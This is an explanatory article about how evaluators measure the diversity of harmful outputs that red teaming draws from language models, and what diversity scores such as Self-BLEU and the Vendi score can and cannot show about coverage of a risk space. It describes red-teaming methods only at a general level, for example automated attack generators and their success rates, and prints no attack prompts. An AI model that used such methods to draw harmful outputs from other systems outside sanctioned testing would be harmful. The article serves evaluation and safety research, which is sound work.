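# Measuring the diversity of harmful model outputs, and whether diversity scores show coverage of a risk space

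## What diversity, coverage and severity mean for a set of model outputs

Language models sometimes produce text that could help someone do harm. Evaluators collect such texts to learn how a model fails, and some also measure how varied the texts are. High variety is weaker evidence than it seems that evaluators have explored most of the harm a model could do in a given field, though some treat it as a sign that they have.

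Suppose an evaluator collects 100 texts about fraud from each of two models. She computes the average distance between the texts in each collection, where 0 means that all 100 texts are identical. Model A scores 0.40 and model B scores 0.30. She can conclude from these scores that A's texts are further apart on average by her measure, but not that A can produce more kinds of fraud or that A is more dangerous.

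### The basic terms

Each collection of 100 texts is an output set, meaning the texts from one model or method that an evaluator scores together. Fraud is the risk domain, or field of possible harm. Other risk domains include cyber offence and biological weapons. The risk space of fraud is all the distinct kinds of harm in that domain, whether or not anyone has listed them. A taxonomy is a written list of categories that divides the domain. For instance, *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) divides fraud and deception into financial scams, phishing, document forgery, market manipulation, academic dishonesty and spam. The risk space also includes kinds of harm that have no category of their own in this list, such as insurance fraud.

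To compare texts by meaning, evaluators usually use a model called an encoder to turn each text into an embedding, a vector of several hundred or several thousand numbers. A good encoder places similar texts close together. The cosine distance between two embeddings is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. A diversity score is a single number for how varied a set of outputs is. The evaluator in the example used the most common embedding-based score, the average cosine distance over all pairs of texts.

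Harmful texts for such studies often come from red teaming, which is testing a model by searching for inputs that make it produce harmful or forbidden outputs. Elicitation is the wider term for the prompts, tools and sampling that testers use to draw behaviour out of a model. Red teamers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use the term "judge" for whoever or whatever decides which attempts succeeded. The judge may be a person, another language model or a simple program that looks for certain words.

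### Why evaluators care about variety

An attack success rate measures how often a model fails, but not how many different ways it fails. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer in 60 of 100 attempts. One produces 60 phishing messages, while the other produces ten texts in each of the six fraud categories. The rates are the same, but the developers need to fix different problems.

The difference matters more because developers reuse what red teamers find. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes how the company turns the results of a red-teaming campaign into automated tests for later models. It also says that automated red-teaming systems at the time tended either to repeat known attacks or to produce new ones that did not work. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) argues for automating the work partly because human-made attack data lacks the volume and diversity needed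 to train a model to resist attacks. OpenAI is concerned here with varied attacks, which need not produce varied outputs. The same reasoning applies to outputs, though, because a filter that engineers have tuned on 60 versions of one failure may do little against a failure of another kind.

A large dataset can hide this sort of repetition. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or use red-teaming datasets. One had worked with BeaverTails, a widely used collection of harmful questions and answers. This person said that it lists more than 100 harmful actions but that most entries reword the same action.

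### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Diversity is the degree to which the outputs in a set differ from one another. A set of one hundred copies of the same phishing message has no diversity, and replacing fifty of them with copies of a spam message adds some. Stirling (2007) points out in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society* that diversity is a property of a whole system, not of its individual elements, so no single text can be diverse. An evaluator can compute an embedding-based diversity score without knowing anything about fraud. The calculation uses only the texts in the set, so it doesn't account for any that are absent.

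Coverage is the share of a stated reference list that a set of outputs reaches. If model A produces only phishing and market manipulation texts, its outputs cover two of the taxonomy's six categories, or a third. Red teamers often use the word more broadly. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), an account of a public red-teaming exercise, describes the main aim of red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's entire "harm surface". That would be coverage of the whole risk space, which can't be calculated as a share because nobody has a complete list of the risks. The same work reports the criticism that popular harm typologies are too general to apply to most real deployments.

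The practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether a dataset can be representative. One considered a dataset representative because it held examples from every category of a published taxonomy, though the interviewers note that participants rarely asked whether the taxonomy was complete. Another, who runs competitions in which people try to break models, said, "You can never say this is representative because it's kind of a moving target." The second view seems right for the risk space, but calling a dataset representative of a fixed taxonomy is defensible if the evaluator names the taxonomy.

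Severity is how much harm an output could do if someone used it. Unlike diversity, it can be judged for a single text. A clumsy spam message and a workable plan to manipulate a market are both fraud, but the plan could do far more damage. An answer can also look harmful without being severe. Another practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that a model may respond to a dangerous request with inaccurate or fictional instructions that pose no real risk. A set of one hundred different answers like that would be diverse but have almost no severity.

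Breadth of capability is the number of distinct harmful tasks that a model can help complete, as opposed to write about. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) observes that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't test whether a user could do anything with it. The paper proposes dividing people's performance on a task with the model by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. A ratio of 1 means that the model added nothing. Suppose a model writes fluently in all six fraud categories but raises the ratio above 1 only for phishing and spam. Its outputs cover the whole taxonomy, but its breadth of capability on those six tasks is two. An evaluator would need a trial for each task to find that out.

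### Variety, balance and disparity

Diversity has several parts, and researchers who study text have often been vague about which one they mean. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 300 papers with "diverse" or "diversity" in the title. Only about 60% of them quantified diversity, using roughly 80 measures under more than 100 names.

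Many attempts to clarify what diversity means start from Stirling, a researcher in science and technology policy who compared uses of the word in ecology, economics, energy policy and other fields. Stirling found three components in all of them. Variety is how many kinds are present. Balance is how evenly the items are spread over those kinds. Disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. Diversity increases when any one of these increases and the other two stay the same.

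Four imaginary output sets of 100 texts each show how the components separate.

| Output set | Phishing | Spam | Market manipulation | Academic dishonesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| L | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| M | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| N | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

K and L contain the same four kinds, so they have equal variety and disparity and differ only in balance. M and N each have two kinds in equal shares. If phishing resembles spam more than it resembles market manipulation, as seems reasonable, N differs from M only in having greater disparity. Variety is harder to isolate. K has twice as many kinds as M, but the additional kinds also introduce new distances, so disparity may change too. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem by drawing between 10 and 50 topics from Wikipedia while keeping the number of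 broader subject areas at ten.

One set can rank above another on one component of diversity and below it on a different one. In one of Stirling's examples, a community of twenty kinds of beetle is less diverse than a community with fewer species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals, because the second community's greater disparity outweighs its lower variety. In another, one might reasonably call an electricity supply less diverse if it draws 90% of its power from one of three very different sources than if it draws equally on three sources that are more alike. How much weight each component deserves is a matter of judgement, and Stirling doubts that any single index could combine all three in a uniquely sound way.

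People also use judgement earlier, when they draw up the categories. Variety cannot exceed the number of types in the taxonomy, as *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* notes, so a finer list allows a higher count. The taxonomy of Ma and colleagues has 15 broad categories and 57 subcategories. Set K has a variety of four when counted by subcategory but only one when counted by broad category, because all 100 texts are fraud.

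Embedding scores do not require a list, but they do not measure the components separately. Su and colleagues tested a range of such measures and found none that responded to only one component. The gap between 0.40 and 0.30 could therefore come from more kinds of text, a more even spread across kinds, larger differences between kinds, or some mixture.

### From texts to a claim

To draw a conclusion about a model from its outputs, an evaluator collects the outputs, represents them in a form a computer can compare, compares them, reduces the comparisons to a number or a picture, and interprets the result. An error at any step affects all the later ones.

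Collection can go wrong when testers work under different instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), which reviews 228 exercises and methods, describes instructions that range from finding any harmful behaviour to testing a single named area such as medicine. Some don't define harm, while others provide a taxonomy with criteria for each category. If only model A's testers had the list of six fraud categories, the difference between its score and model B's may come from the list.

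The encoder may register the wrong kind of difference. When Su and colleagues re-encoded their Wikipedia sentences with an encoder sensitive to writing style, the measures no longer captured differences in subject matter. With such an encoder, a model could get a high score by writing about one fraud in many tones. Word-overlap scores need no encoder, but they similarly treat a paraphrase as something new.

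Comparing the diversity scores of two sets of outputs is misleading when the sets differ in something that affects the score by itself, such as text length. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares news summaries by six language models and finds that several common word-based scores depend heavily on length, with longer texts tending to look less diverse. It recommends reporting length alongside every score and not comparing scores when lengths differ.

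Reducing a set of texts to one number discards how the texts are arranged, and the loss can be large. Suppose model A produced only two different texts, fifty copies of each, and these two are 0.8 apart. Of the 4,950 pairs among its 100 texts, 2,500 have a distance of 0.8 and 2,450 have a distance of 0, so the average distance is 0.40. Suppose also that model B produced 100 different texts, each 0.30 from every other. Its average is 0.30, so model A gets the higher diversity score despite producing only two different texts.

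Some published claims go well beyond the numbers behind them. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) presents a test suite with 120 scenarios per risk domain. To support a claim of "comprehensive coverage", it reports that the average cosine similarity between scenarios in a domain is below 0.7, which means an average cosine distance above 0.3. That result rules out 120 near-copies of one scenario but little else, since model A's two texts would pass the same test. The paper also sorts its scenarios by hand into attack types and checks that each type has a fair share. This is better evidence, but only of balance across the listed types. Social scientists would call this a problem of content validity, meaning that a measure may capture only part of what it is supposed to measure. *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP* (2025) gives the example of a measure of dialect diversity that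 includes only a few major dialects.

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims about attack success rates, which helps clarify what the evaluator can write about her two models. "A's set scored 0.40 and B's scored 0.30" is a descriptive claim, true of these 200 texts. "A produces more varied fraud texts than B" is an inferential claim about outputs she has not seen. To support it, she would need to collect both sets under matched conditions and estimate how much the scores vary between batches. "A is more dangerous than B" is an evaluative claim. She would have to argue that variety is a sound indicator of danger, and that argument would depend largely on severity ratings and trials with users, which she does not have.

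## How diversity scores are computed

The 0.40 and 0.30 in the fraud example are average distances, but the evaluator could have chosen many other formulas. Su and colleagues list 21 that work on embeddings alone, and others work directly on the words. Two formulas can rank the same output sets in opposite orders.

Three small sets of four texts show how this happens. Every text is nine words long and uses no word twice.

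- Set A has two copies of one text and two copies of another. The two texts have no words in common.
- Set B has three copies of one of those texts and one copy of the other.
- Set C has four different texts. All four contain the same three words, and each has six further words that appear in none of the others.

The simplest encoder represents a text by its word counts, so the cosine similarity of two of these texts is the number of words they share divided by nine. Copies therefore have a similarity of 1, the two different texts in sets A and B have a similarity of 0, and every pair in set C has a similarity of 3/9, or 1/3. Modern encoders do much more than count words, but any encoder that produced these similarities would lead to the same embedding scores.

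### Word overlap: distinct-n and Self-BLEU

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the share of n-grams in a set that differ from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams ÷ total number of n-grams

To compute distinct-1 for set A, the evaluator joins the four texts, counts 36 words and finds 18 different ones, which gives 18/36 = 0.50. Set B also gets 0.50, since it has the same 18 words. Set C has 3 + (4 × 6) = 27 different words and gets 0.75. Papers use different values of n. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Diversity in Synthetic Datasets*, used runs of five words. The "n-gram diversity" score in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* adds up the ratios for runs of one to four words, so its maximum is 4.

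Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score for machine translation. BLEU measures how many of a text's n-grams also occur in one or more reference texts. It usually combines several lengths of n-gram and includes a penalty for texts that are shorter than their references. In Self-BLEU the other outputs in the set serve as the references:

Self-BLEU = average over all texts of BLEU(text, all the other texts)

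A high Self-BLEU means a lot of repetition, so many researchers report 1 − Self-BLEU instead. Computed on single words, Self-BLEU is 1 for set A because every word of each text also occurs in that text's copy, so diversity is 0. In set C, three of each text's nine words also occur in other texts, so Self-BLEU is 0.33 and diversity is 0.67.

Researchers use the name Self-BLEU for more than one calculation. The formula above follows *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (2023), which pools all the other texts as references. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* instead describes Self-BLEU as comparing texts in pairs. In set A, each text matches one of the other three completely and the remaining two not at all, so averaging over pairs gives 0.33, the same as for set C. The diversity of set A is therefore 0 or 0.67, depending on which version the evaluator's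 software implements.

Self-BLEU has long been used in automated red teaming. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested several ways of having one model write questions that might provoke offensive replies from a chatbot. They measured each question's similarity to the others by finding its highest BLEU score against a sample of 1,000 questions. The most effective method was reinforcement learning, which rewarded the question-writing model for drawing offensive replies. One version drew them more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word. Word overlap is a reasonable way to detect that kind of repetition, and the researchers reported similar results with other diversity measures. However, their scores measured the diversity of the questions, not of the chatbot's harmful replies.

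Red-teaming researchers still use Self-BLEU. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) lists it and the cosine distance between embeddings as the popular measures in the field. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 − Self-BLEU on single words as its main diversity score, for consistency with earlier work. That is a fair reason, but it means that recent diversity results are often based on a count of repeated words.

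### Mean distance and nearest-neighbour distance

The evaluator's score in the fraud example was the mean pairwise cosine distance:

mean pairwise distance = sum of the distances over all pairs ÷ number of pairs

Four texts form six pairs. In set A, four of the pairs are 1 apart and two are 0 apart, so the mean distance is 4/6, or 0.667. In set C, all six pairs are 2/3 apart, so the mean distance is also 0.667. The two sets get the same score even though set A has only two different texts and set C has four.

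One remedy is to look only at each text's closest neighbours. The evaluator picks a number k, averages each text's k smallest distances, and then averages those results over all the texts:

k-nearest-neighbour distance = average over all texts of (sum of the text's k smallest distances ÷ k)

With k = 1, a version that Su and colleagues call Chamfer distance, set A scores 0 because every text has an exact copy. Set C scores 0.667.

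With k = 1, this remedy ranks set B above set A, even though B is more lopsided. B scores 0.25 because it contains one text without a copy, while A contains none. With k = 2 the order reverses, and A scores 0.50 and B 0.25. With k = 3 every text's neighbours are all the other texts, so the score is the mean pairwise distance again. As k increases, the score changes from a test for near-copies to a measure of overall spread.

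### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a score that one can read as a number of items. A set of m completely dissimilar texts scores m, and a set of identical texts scores 1 however large it is. The calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of texts, including each text with itself, and arrange the results in an n × n table K, where n is the number of texts.
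2. Divide every entry by n.
3. Find the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of the resulting matrix.
4. Compute exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), counting 0 ln 0 as 0.

Each eigenvalue belongs to one direction in the embedding space and measures how much of the set lies along that direction. The eigenvalues are nonnegative and add up to 1, so they work like shares. The sum in step 4 is the Shannon entropy of those shares, which is larger when the shares are more numerous and more equal. Taking the exponential turns the entropy into an effective number.

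For the example, the tables of similarities are:

```
Set A                 Set C
1   1   0   0         1    1/3  1/3  1/3
1   1   0   0         1/3  1    1/3  1/3
0   0   1   1         1/3  1/3  1    1/3
0   0   1   1         1/3  1/3  1/3  1
```

Divided by 4, the eigenvalues for set A are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which give an entropy of 0.693 and a Vendi score of 2.00. Those for set C are 0.5, 0.167, 0.167 and 0.167, which give an entropy of 1.242 and a Vendi score of 3.46.

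The two sets tie on mean distance because every row in both tables adds up to 2, and the mean distance depends only on that total. Dividing 2 by 4 also gives the largest eigenvalue, 0.5, which represents what the four texts have in common. The Vendi scores differ because they also depend on how the similarity is arranged. In set A, the remaining 0.5 lies along a single direction, the contrast between the two texts, while in set C it is spread over three directions because each text differs from all the others.

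The Vendi score also reverses the ranking of the two fraud models. Model A, whose output is two texts repeated fifty times each, had the higher mean distance, but its Vendi score is 1.96, compared with 7.19 for model B's 100 different texts.

Friedman and Dieng make a related point about texts that vary in more than one way. Suppose each of four texts has a kind of fraud (phishing or market manipulation) and a kind of victim (a person or a company). Two texts have a similarity of 1 if they match on both features, 0.5 if they match on one, and 0 if they match on neither. If two phishing texts target people and two market manipulation texts target companies, the set has only two kinds of text, and its Vendi score is 2.00. If the set instead contains each of the four combinations once, the score is 2.83. The mean distance is 0.667 in both cases.

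Another weakness of the mean distance is that it levels off as the number of kinds of output grows. In a large set split equally among completely dissimilar kinds, it is about 0.50 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.88 for eight. The corresponding Vendi scores are 2, 4 and 8.

These round numbers depend on unrelated texts having a similarity of 0, which is often not the case with real encoders. Su and colleagues warn that embeddings can be unevenly spread through the space (anisotropy), which affects the scores. If an encoder gives even unrelated texts a similarity well above 0, the Vendi score will be lower than the number of unrelated texts. Even if unrelated texts did have a similarity of 0, model B's score of 7.19 would mean that its set is as diverse, under this encoder, as about seven unrelated texts, not that the model produces seven kinds of fraud.

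### Hill numbers and rare outputs

The Vendi score comes from ecology, where researchers had long wanted to express the diversity of a community as an effective number of species. Their standard tool is a family of formulas called Hill numbers. If pᵢ is the share of individuals that belong to species i, the Hill number of order q is:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The order q controls how much weight common species get relative to rare ones. Order 0 is the number of species present. Order 1, which is defined as a limit, is the exponential of the Shannon entropy. At infinite order, only the most common species matters, and the result is 1 divided by its share.

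Hill numbers need a list of species and treat all species as equally different. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2024) proves a theorem that removes the need for a list. When a set contains only identical copies of several completely dissimilar items, the non-zero eigenvalues in the Vendi calculation equal the shares of those items. In Set B, for example, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, the shares of its two texts, although the evaluator never labelled the texts. The paper then replaces the shares in the Hill formula with eigenvalues, which gives a Vendi score for each order q. Friedman and Dieng's original score is the Vendi score of order 1.

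| Order q | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.87 | 3.73 |
| 1 | 1.75 | 3.46 |
| 2 | 1.60 | 3.00 |
| infinite | 1.33 | 2.00 |

The order matters most when a few outputs are very unlike the rest. Suppose that 97 of 100 outputs are copies of one phishing message and the other three are unrelated to it and to one another. The set contains four kinds of text, but its Vendi score is only 1.18 at order 1, the usual choice, compared with 1.65 at order 0.5. The usual score therefore barely reflects the three unusual outputs, which may be the ones an evaluator looking for unusual failures most needs to read. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generative models, and infinite order for detecting duplicates. Their evidence comes from image models, but the arithmetic is the same for text.

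### DCScore and graph entropy

Zhu and colleagues wanted a score with similar properties that would be cheaper to compute on large datasets. Their DCScore treats diversity as a problem of telling texts apart. For each text, the calculation converts its similarities to all the texts in the set, itself included, into probabilities that add up to 1. The score is the sum of the probabilities that the texts assign to themselves:

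DCScore = Σᵢ [ exp(Kᵢᵢ/τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(Kᵢⱼ/τ) ]

Here Kᵢⱼ is the similarity of texts i and j, and τ is a setting called the temperature. A text with an exact copy cannot get a probability above one half, because the copy gets the same probability.

Zhu and colleagues used cosine similarity and a temperature of 1 in most of their experiments. This gives each text in set A a probability of 0.366, so the set scores 1.46. Set C scores 1.57. The difference is small because a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities close to equal. Even four completely dissimilar texts would score only 1.90, although Zhu and colleagues describe the score as running from 1 to n. At a temperature of 0.1, set A scores 2.00 and set C scores 3.98, much nearer to the number of different texts in each. But in their experiments, very low temperatures often made the score a poorer guide to how varied the generated texts should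 have been. A DCScore is therefore hard to interpret if its temperature isn't reported.

DCScore can be faster to compute than the Vendi score, depending on the similarity function. With a non-linear function, DCScore took about a quarter as long as the Vendi score on 64,000 short movie reviews. With a plain inner product of embeddings, the Vendi score can be computed by a shortcut and was faster than DCScore. For a few hundred harmful outputs, either is fast enough.

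Graph entropy measures how evenly each text's distances are distributed. For text i, the evaluator divides each distance dᵢⱼ by the sum of all that text's distances, which gives shares fᵢⱼ. She then computes the entropy of the shares and adds up the results for all the texts:

graph entropy = Σᵢ ( −Σⱼ fᵢⱼ ln fᵢⱼ )

In set A, each text is at distances 0, 1 and 1 from the others. The shares are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, so the entropy for each text is 0.693 and the total for the four texts is 2.77. In set C, each text is equally distant from the other three, so the entropy for each text is ln 3, or 1.099, and the total is 4.39.

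This score did best overall in the tests by Su and colleagues, but dividing by the sum removes all information about how large the distances are. Four texts that are each 0.01 from the others would also score 4.39, as would four texts with nothing in common. If all the texts are identical, every distance is 0 and the shares are undefined. It therefore seems wise to report graph entropy together with a score that depends on the size of the distances.

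The table gives the results for all three sets.

| Score | Set A | Set B | Set C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 1 − Self-BLEU (single words, pooled references) | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance (k = 1) | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Vendi score (order 1) | 2.00 | 1.75 | 3.46 |
| DCScore (temperature 1) | 1.46 | 1.37 | 1.57 |
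| Graph entropy | 2.77 | 1.10 | 4.39 |

Set C ranks first on every score, though it ties with A on mean distance. B ranks above A on self-BLEU and nearest-neighbour distance because one of its texts has no copy. The two tie on distinct-1, and A ranks above B on the remaining four scores because it is better balanced.

### Text length and agreement between word-based scores

A diversity score can change with how the evaluator prepares the texts, even when the model and the formula stay the same. The best-documented example is text length.

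Longer texts repeat more words, if only because common words such as "the" recur. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* shows how strong this effect is in human-written news. Full articles from one dataset, averaging 452 words, had an n-gram diversity of 2.64, while the first three sentences of the same articles, averaging 76 words, scored 3.04. On the same dataset, summaries by six language models scored between 2.67 and 3.12, so shortening the articles changed the score by almost as much as the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring models.

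The researchers found that scores based on the share of different words or n-grams correlate strongly with length, scores based on pairwise similarity correlate moderately, and Self-BLEU correlates only weakly. But Self-BLEU left little room to tell most of the six models apart on these summaries, because four of them scored 0.002 or less and the highest score was 0.047.

To control for length, the researchers cut all the summaries of each article to the length of the shortest one, which changed how the models ranked on compression ratio. This ratio is the size of the joined texts divided by their size after compression with a standard program. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. Before the cut, StableLM had the highest ratio, at 2.72, and Llama-2 had 2.54. Afterwards, Llama-2 had the highest, at 2.96, and StableLM had 2.39. StableLM had also written the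 longest summaries, so their length probably accounted for much of its apparent repetitiveness.

Cutting texts hides any repetition that comes late in them, and the evaluator has to recompute every score whenever a new model produces shorter outputs than the rest. If the part of a harmful output that matters comes after a long introduction, a short excerpt may contain only the introduction.

The same researchers also checked how closely the scores agree. The compression ratio correlated moderately to highly with most of the other n-gram scores, so computing all of them adds little, but it correlated only weakly with Self-BLEU. Self-repetition, which measures the repetition of four-word sequences across texts, was only moderately related to the rest. They therefore recommend reporting the compression ratio, self-repetition and Self-BLEU, along with a second compression ratio computed on parts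 of speech instead of words. BERTScore, a version of pairwise similarity that uses embeddings of individual words, barely changed between sources, and they found it of limited use.

Agreement between these scores is limited evidence that they are accurate. The n-gram scores all measure repeated strings of words, so they can agree with each other and still be wrong about whether two texts mean the same thing. The rankings also changed between the two news datasets for every score except Self-BLEU, which suggests that a ranking of models on fraud texts might not hold for cyber offence texts.

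### Number of outputs and duplicates

Model B's fraud texts are convenient for studying sample size because every pair is the same distance apart. Suppose the evaluator collects 10, 100 or 1,000 such texts.

| Number of texts | Mean pairwise distance | Vendi score, order 1 | Vendi score, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 3.24 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 7.19 | 2.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 14.59 | 2.04 |

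The mean distance stays at 0.30. More generally, when outputs are drawn independently from the same model, the expected distance does not depend on sample size, because every pair is a random draw of two outputs. A larger sample only makes the estimate less variable.

The Vendi score of order 1 more than quadruples between 10 and 1,000 texts. Each new text differs from all the earlier ones, so it adds a new direction with a small eigenvalue. With 10 texts, the nine small eigenvalues add up to 0.27, and with 1,000 texts, the 999 small ones add up to 0.30. Spreading nearly the same total over far more directions raises the entropy, and therefore the score. The score of order 2 settles quickly because it squares the eigenvalues, so the small ones barely affect it.

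Whether the score keeps growing with sample size depends on the similarity function. Ospanov and Farnia (2024) tested this on images in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*. Cosine similarity limits the score because the number of non-zero eigenvalues can't exceed the number of dimensions in the embedding. With 768-dimensional embeddings, the score had almost levelled off at 5,000 images. With a Gaussian similarity function, which sets no such limit, it was still rising noticeably at 20,000. They proved that scores of order 2 and above converge for any standard similarity function, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the sample size. They also proposed a version of the order-1 score that keeps only the largest t eigenvalues and spreads the remaining share equally over them. The sample size it needs is roughly proportional to t.

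Red teamers often have a few hundred harmful outputs and an encoder with several hundred dimensions or more, which is far too few outputs to expect the order-1 score to converge. Low orders are the ones that respond to rare outputs, but convergence is guaranteed only for order 2 and above. An evaluator who cares about rare failures can still use a low order if she compares sets of equal size and doesn't present the score as a fixed property of the model.

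Other scores change with sample size too. Distinct-n tends to fall, since later texts reuse words from earlier ones. Self-BLEU with pooled references tends to rise because each text has more others it could match, and nearest-neighbour distance tends to fall for the same reason. Graph entropy is a sum over texts, so its maximum rises from 4.39 for 4 texts to about 460 for 100.

The usual solution is to compare random subsets of equal size. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* does this for Self-BLEU because different red-teaming methods find different numbers of successful test cases. It draws 100 subsets of the same size from each collection and averages their scores to reduce the effect of chance in any single draw. This makes the comparison fair, but the score no longer reflects how many cases each method found, so that number should appear beside it.

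If the evaluator accidentally includes every text in set C twice, the Vendi score stays at 3.46, because Friedman and Dieng designed it to depend on each distinct item's share of the set, not on the number of copies. DCScore also stays the same. But the mean distance falls from 0.667 to 0.571, distinct-1 from 0.75 to 0.375, and the nearest-neighbour distance to 0.

Removing duplicates can also have a large effect. Without its copies, set A consists of two unrelated texts, so its mean distance rises from 0.667 to 1 while its Vendi score stays at 2.00. In set B, the Vendi score changes too, from 1.75 to 2.00, because removing the copies also removes the imbalance. Keeping copies makes sense if the evaluator wants to describe what a model tends to produce, and removing them makes sense if she wants to know how many different texts it produced.

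### Encoder, similarity function and incidental details

Embedding scores also depend on which texts the encoder treats as similar. Suppose the four texts in set C are paraphrases with much the same meaning but mostly different words. The word-count encoder gives each pair a similarity of 0.33, but an encoder that responds to meaning might give 0.90. The mean distance would then fall from 0.667 to 0.10 and the Vendi score from 3.46 to 1.42, although the texts are the same. Scores from different encoders are therefore not comparable, even when both encoders are good.

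An encoder can also depart from human judgement when texts share an opening. Zhu and colleagues asked three people to compare the diversity of generated datasets, in some of which many texts began with identical passages. The raters tended to disregard those passages, but DCScore took the whole text into account. Its rank correlation with the human judgements was about 0.79 in these cases, which is still fairly close agreement, compared with 0.88 to 0.90 in the others. If one model opens every harmful answer with the same warning and another does not, part of the difference in their scores may come from the warning.

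The similarity function, or kernel, turns embeddings into the entries of the table K. Cosine similarity is one option. The Gaussian kernel is another, and it equals exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between two embeddings and σ is a width that the evaluator chooses. A small width makes similarity drop off quickly, so that moderately different texts count as almost unrelated. For the example sets, with embeddings scaled to length 1, the Vendi scores are:

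| Kernel | Set A | Set C |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 2.00 | 3.46 |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 1.87 | 2.88 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 3.97 |

By changing the kernel alone, an evaluator could report that set C contains the equivalent of three texts or four.

Generated texts often include names, places, employers and amounts of money that have little to do with the kind of harm but can raise diversity scores. Suppose a model produces one nine-word message four times and changes only the name, the town and the employer. Each pair shares six of the nine words. With the word-count encoder, the mean distance is 0.33 and the Vendi score is 2.31. If the evaluator first masks these details by replacing each with a general label such as "NAME", the four texts become identical, so the mean distance drops to 0 and the Vendi score to 1. Encoders that respond to meaning may give names less weight than a word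 count does, but there is no reason to assume that they give names no weight.

Results from Deng and colleagues suggest that details of this sort can raise or lower a word-overlap score. They had a language model rewrite red-teaming prompts from the point of view of invented people. Without these personas, the average diversity score was 0.592. Each of two fixed expert personas lowered the score, to 0.553 and 0.580, because all the prompts shared elements of the same persona. When the system generated new personas of ordinary users as it went along, the score rose to 0.670. Deng and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to markers such as age, occupation and location. The experiment scored prompts and did not test masking, but the same formula would respond to such markers in outputs in the same way.

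Masking can erase real differences between harms. In a study of fraud, for example, the intended victim may be part of what distinguishes one harm from another. An evaluator can compute the score with and without masking. If a large difference between two models' scores disappears when names and places are masked, it probably didn't come from the kinds of harm the models produce.

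## Tests of whether the scores track real differences

The three small sets show how each formula treats known similarities. To test whether a score also ranks real texts correctly, researchers need collections whose diversity they already know, either because they built them from labelled material or because people have judged them. On such collections, the better embedding scores are fairly good at telling texts about a few subjects from texts about many. They are much worse at telling different methods from different wordings of one method, which is often the distinction that matters for harmful outputs.

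### A benchmark built on Wikipedia

Su and colleagues built a benchmark called EmbDivBench to test their 21 embedding scores, which they sort into four families:

- Distance-based scores combine the distances between texts directly. Mean pairwise distance and nearest-neighbour distance belong here.
- Geometry-based scores measure how much space the embeddings take up. Cluster inertia, for example, groups the embeddings into clusters and adds up the squared distances from each embedding to the centre of its cluster.
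- Distribution-based scores, such as the Vendi score and DCScore, measure how the embeddings are spread out, often with an entropy.
- Graph-based scores treat the texts as points in a network and the distances as the lengths of its links. Graph entropy is one. Another, minimum-spanning-tree dispersion, is the total length of the shortest set of links that connects every text.

Each test uses a sequence of five sets of 10,000 items. One component of diversity changes along the sequence while the other two stay fixed.

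| Component | What changes over the five sets | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 topics | 10 subject areas, equal shares |
| Balance | From equal shares to one topic with half of the items and the next four with 30% | 50 topics, 10 subject areas |
| Disparity | Topics come from 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 subject areas | 50 topics, equal shares |

The benchmark has a simulated tier and a text tier. In the simulated tier, the items are random points clustered around chosen centres. These need no encoder, so any error comes from the score's formula. In the text tier, the items are sentences from English Wikipedia, each labelled with the topic of its article, and a small encoder called MiniLM turns them into embeddings. The researchers built each sequence of five sets five times, with different random choices each time, and computed Spearman's rank correlation between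 the sets' true order and the order the score gave. The correlation is 1 if the score puts all five sets in the right order and −1 if it reverses them. Swapping two neighbouring sets lowers it to 0.9.

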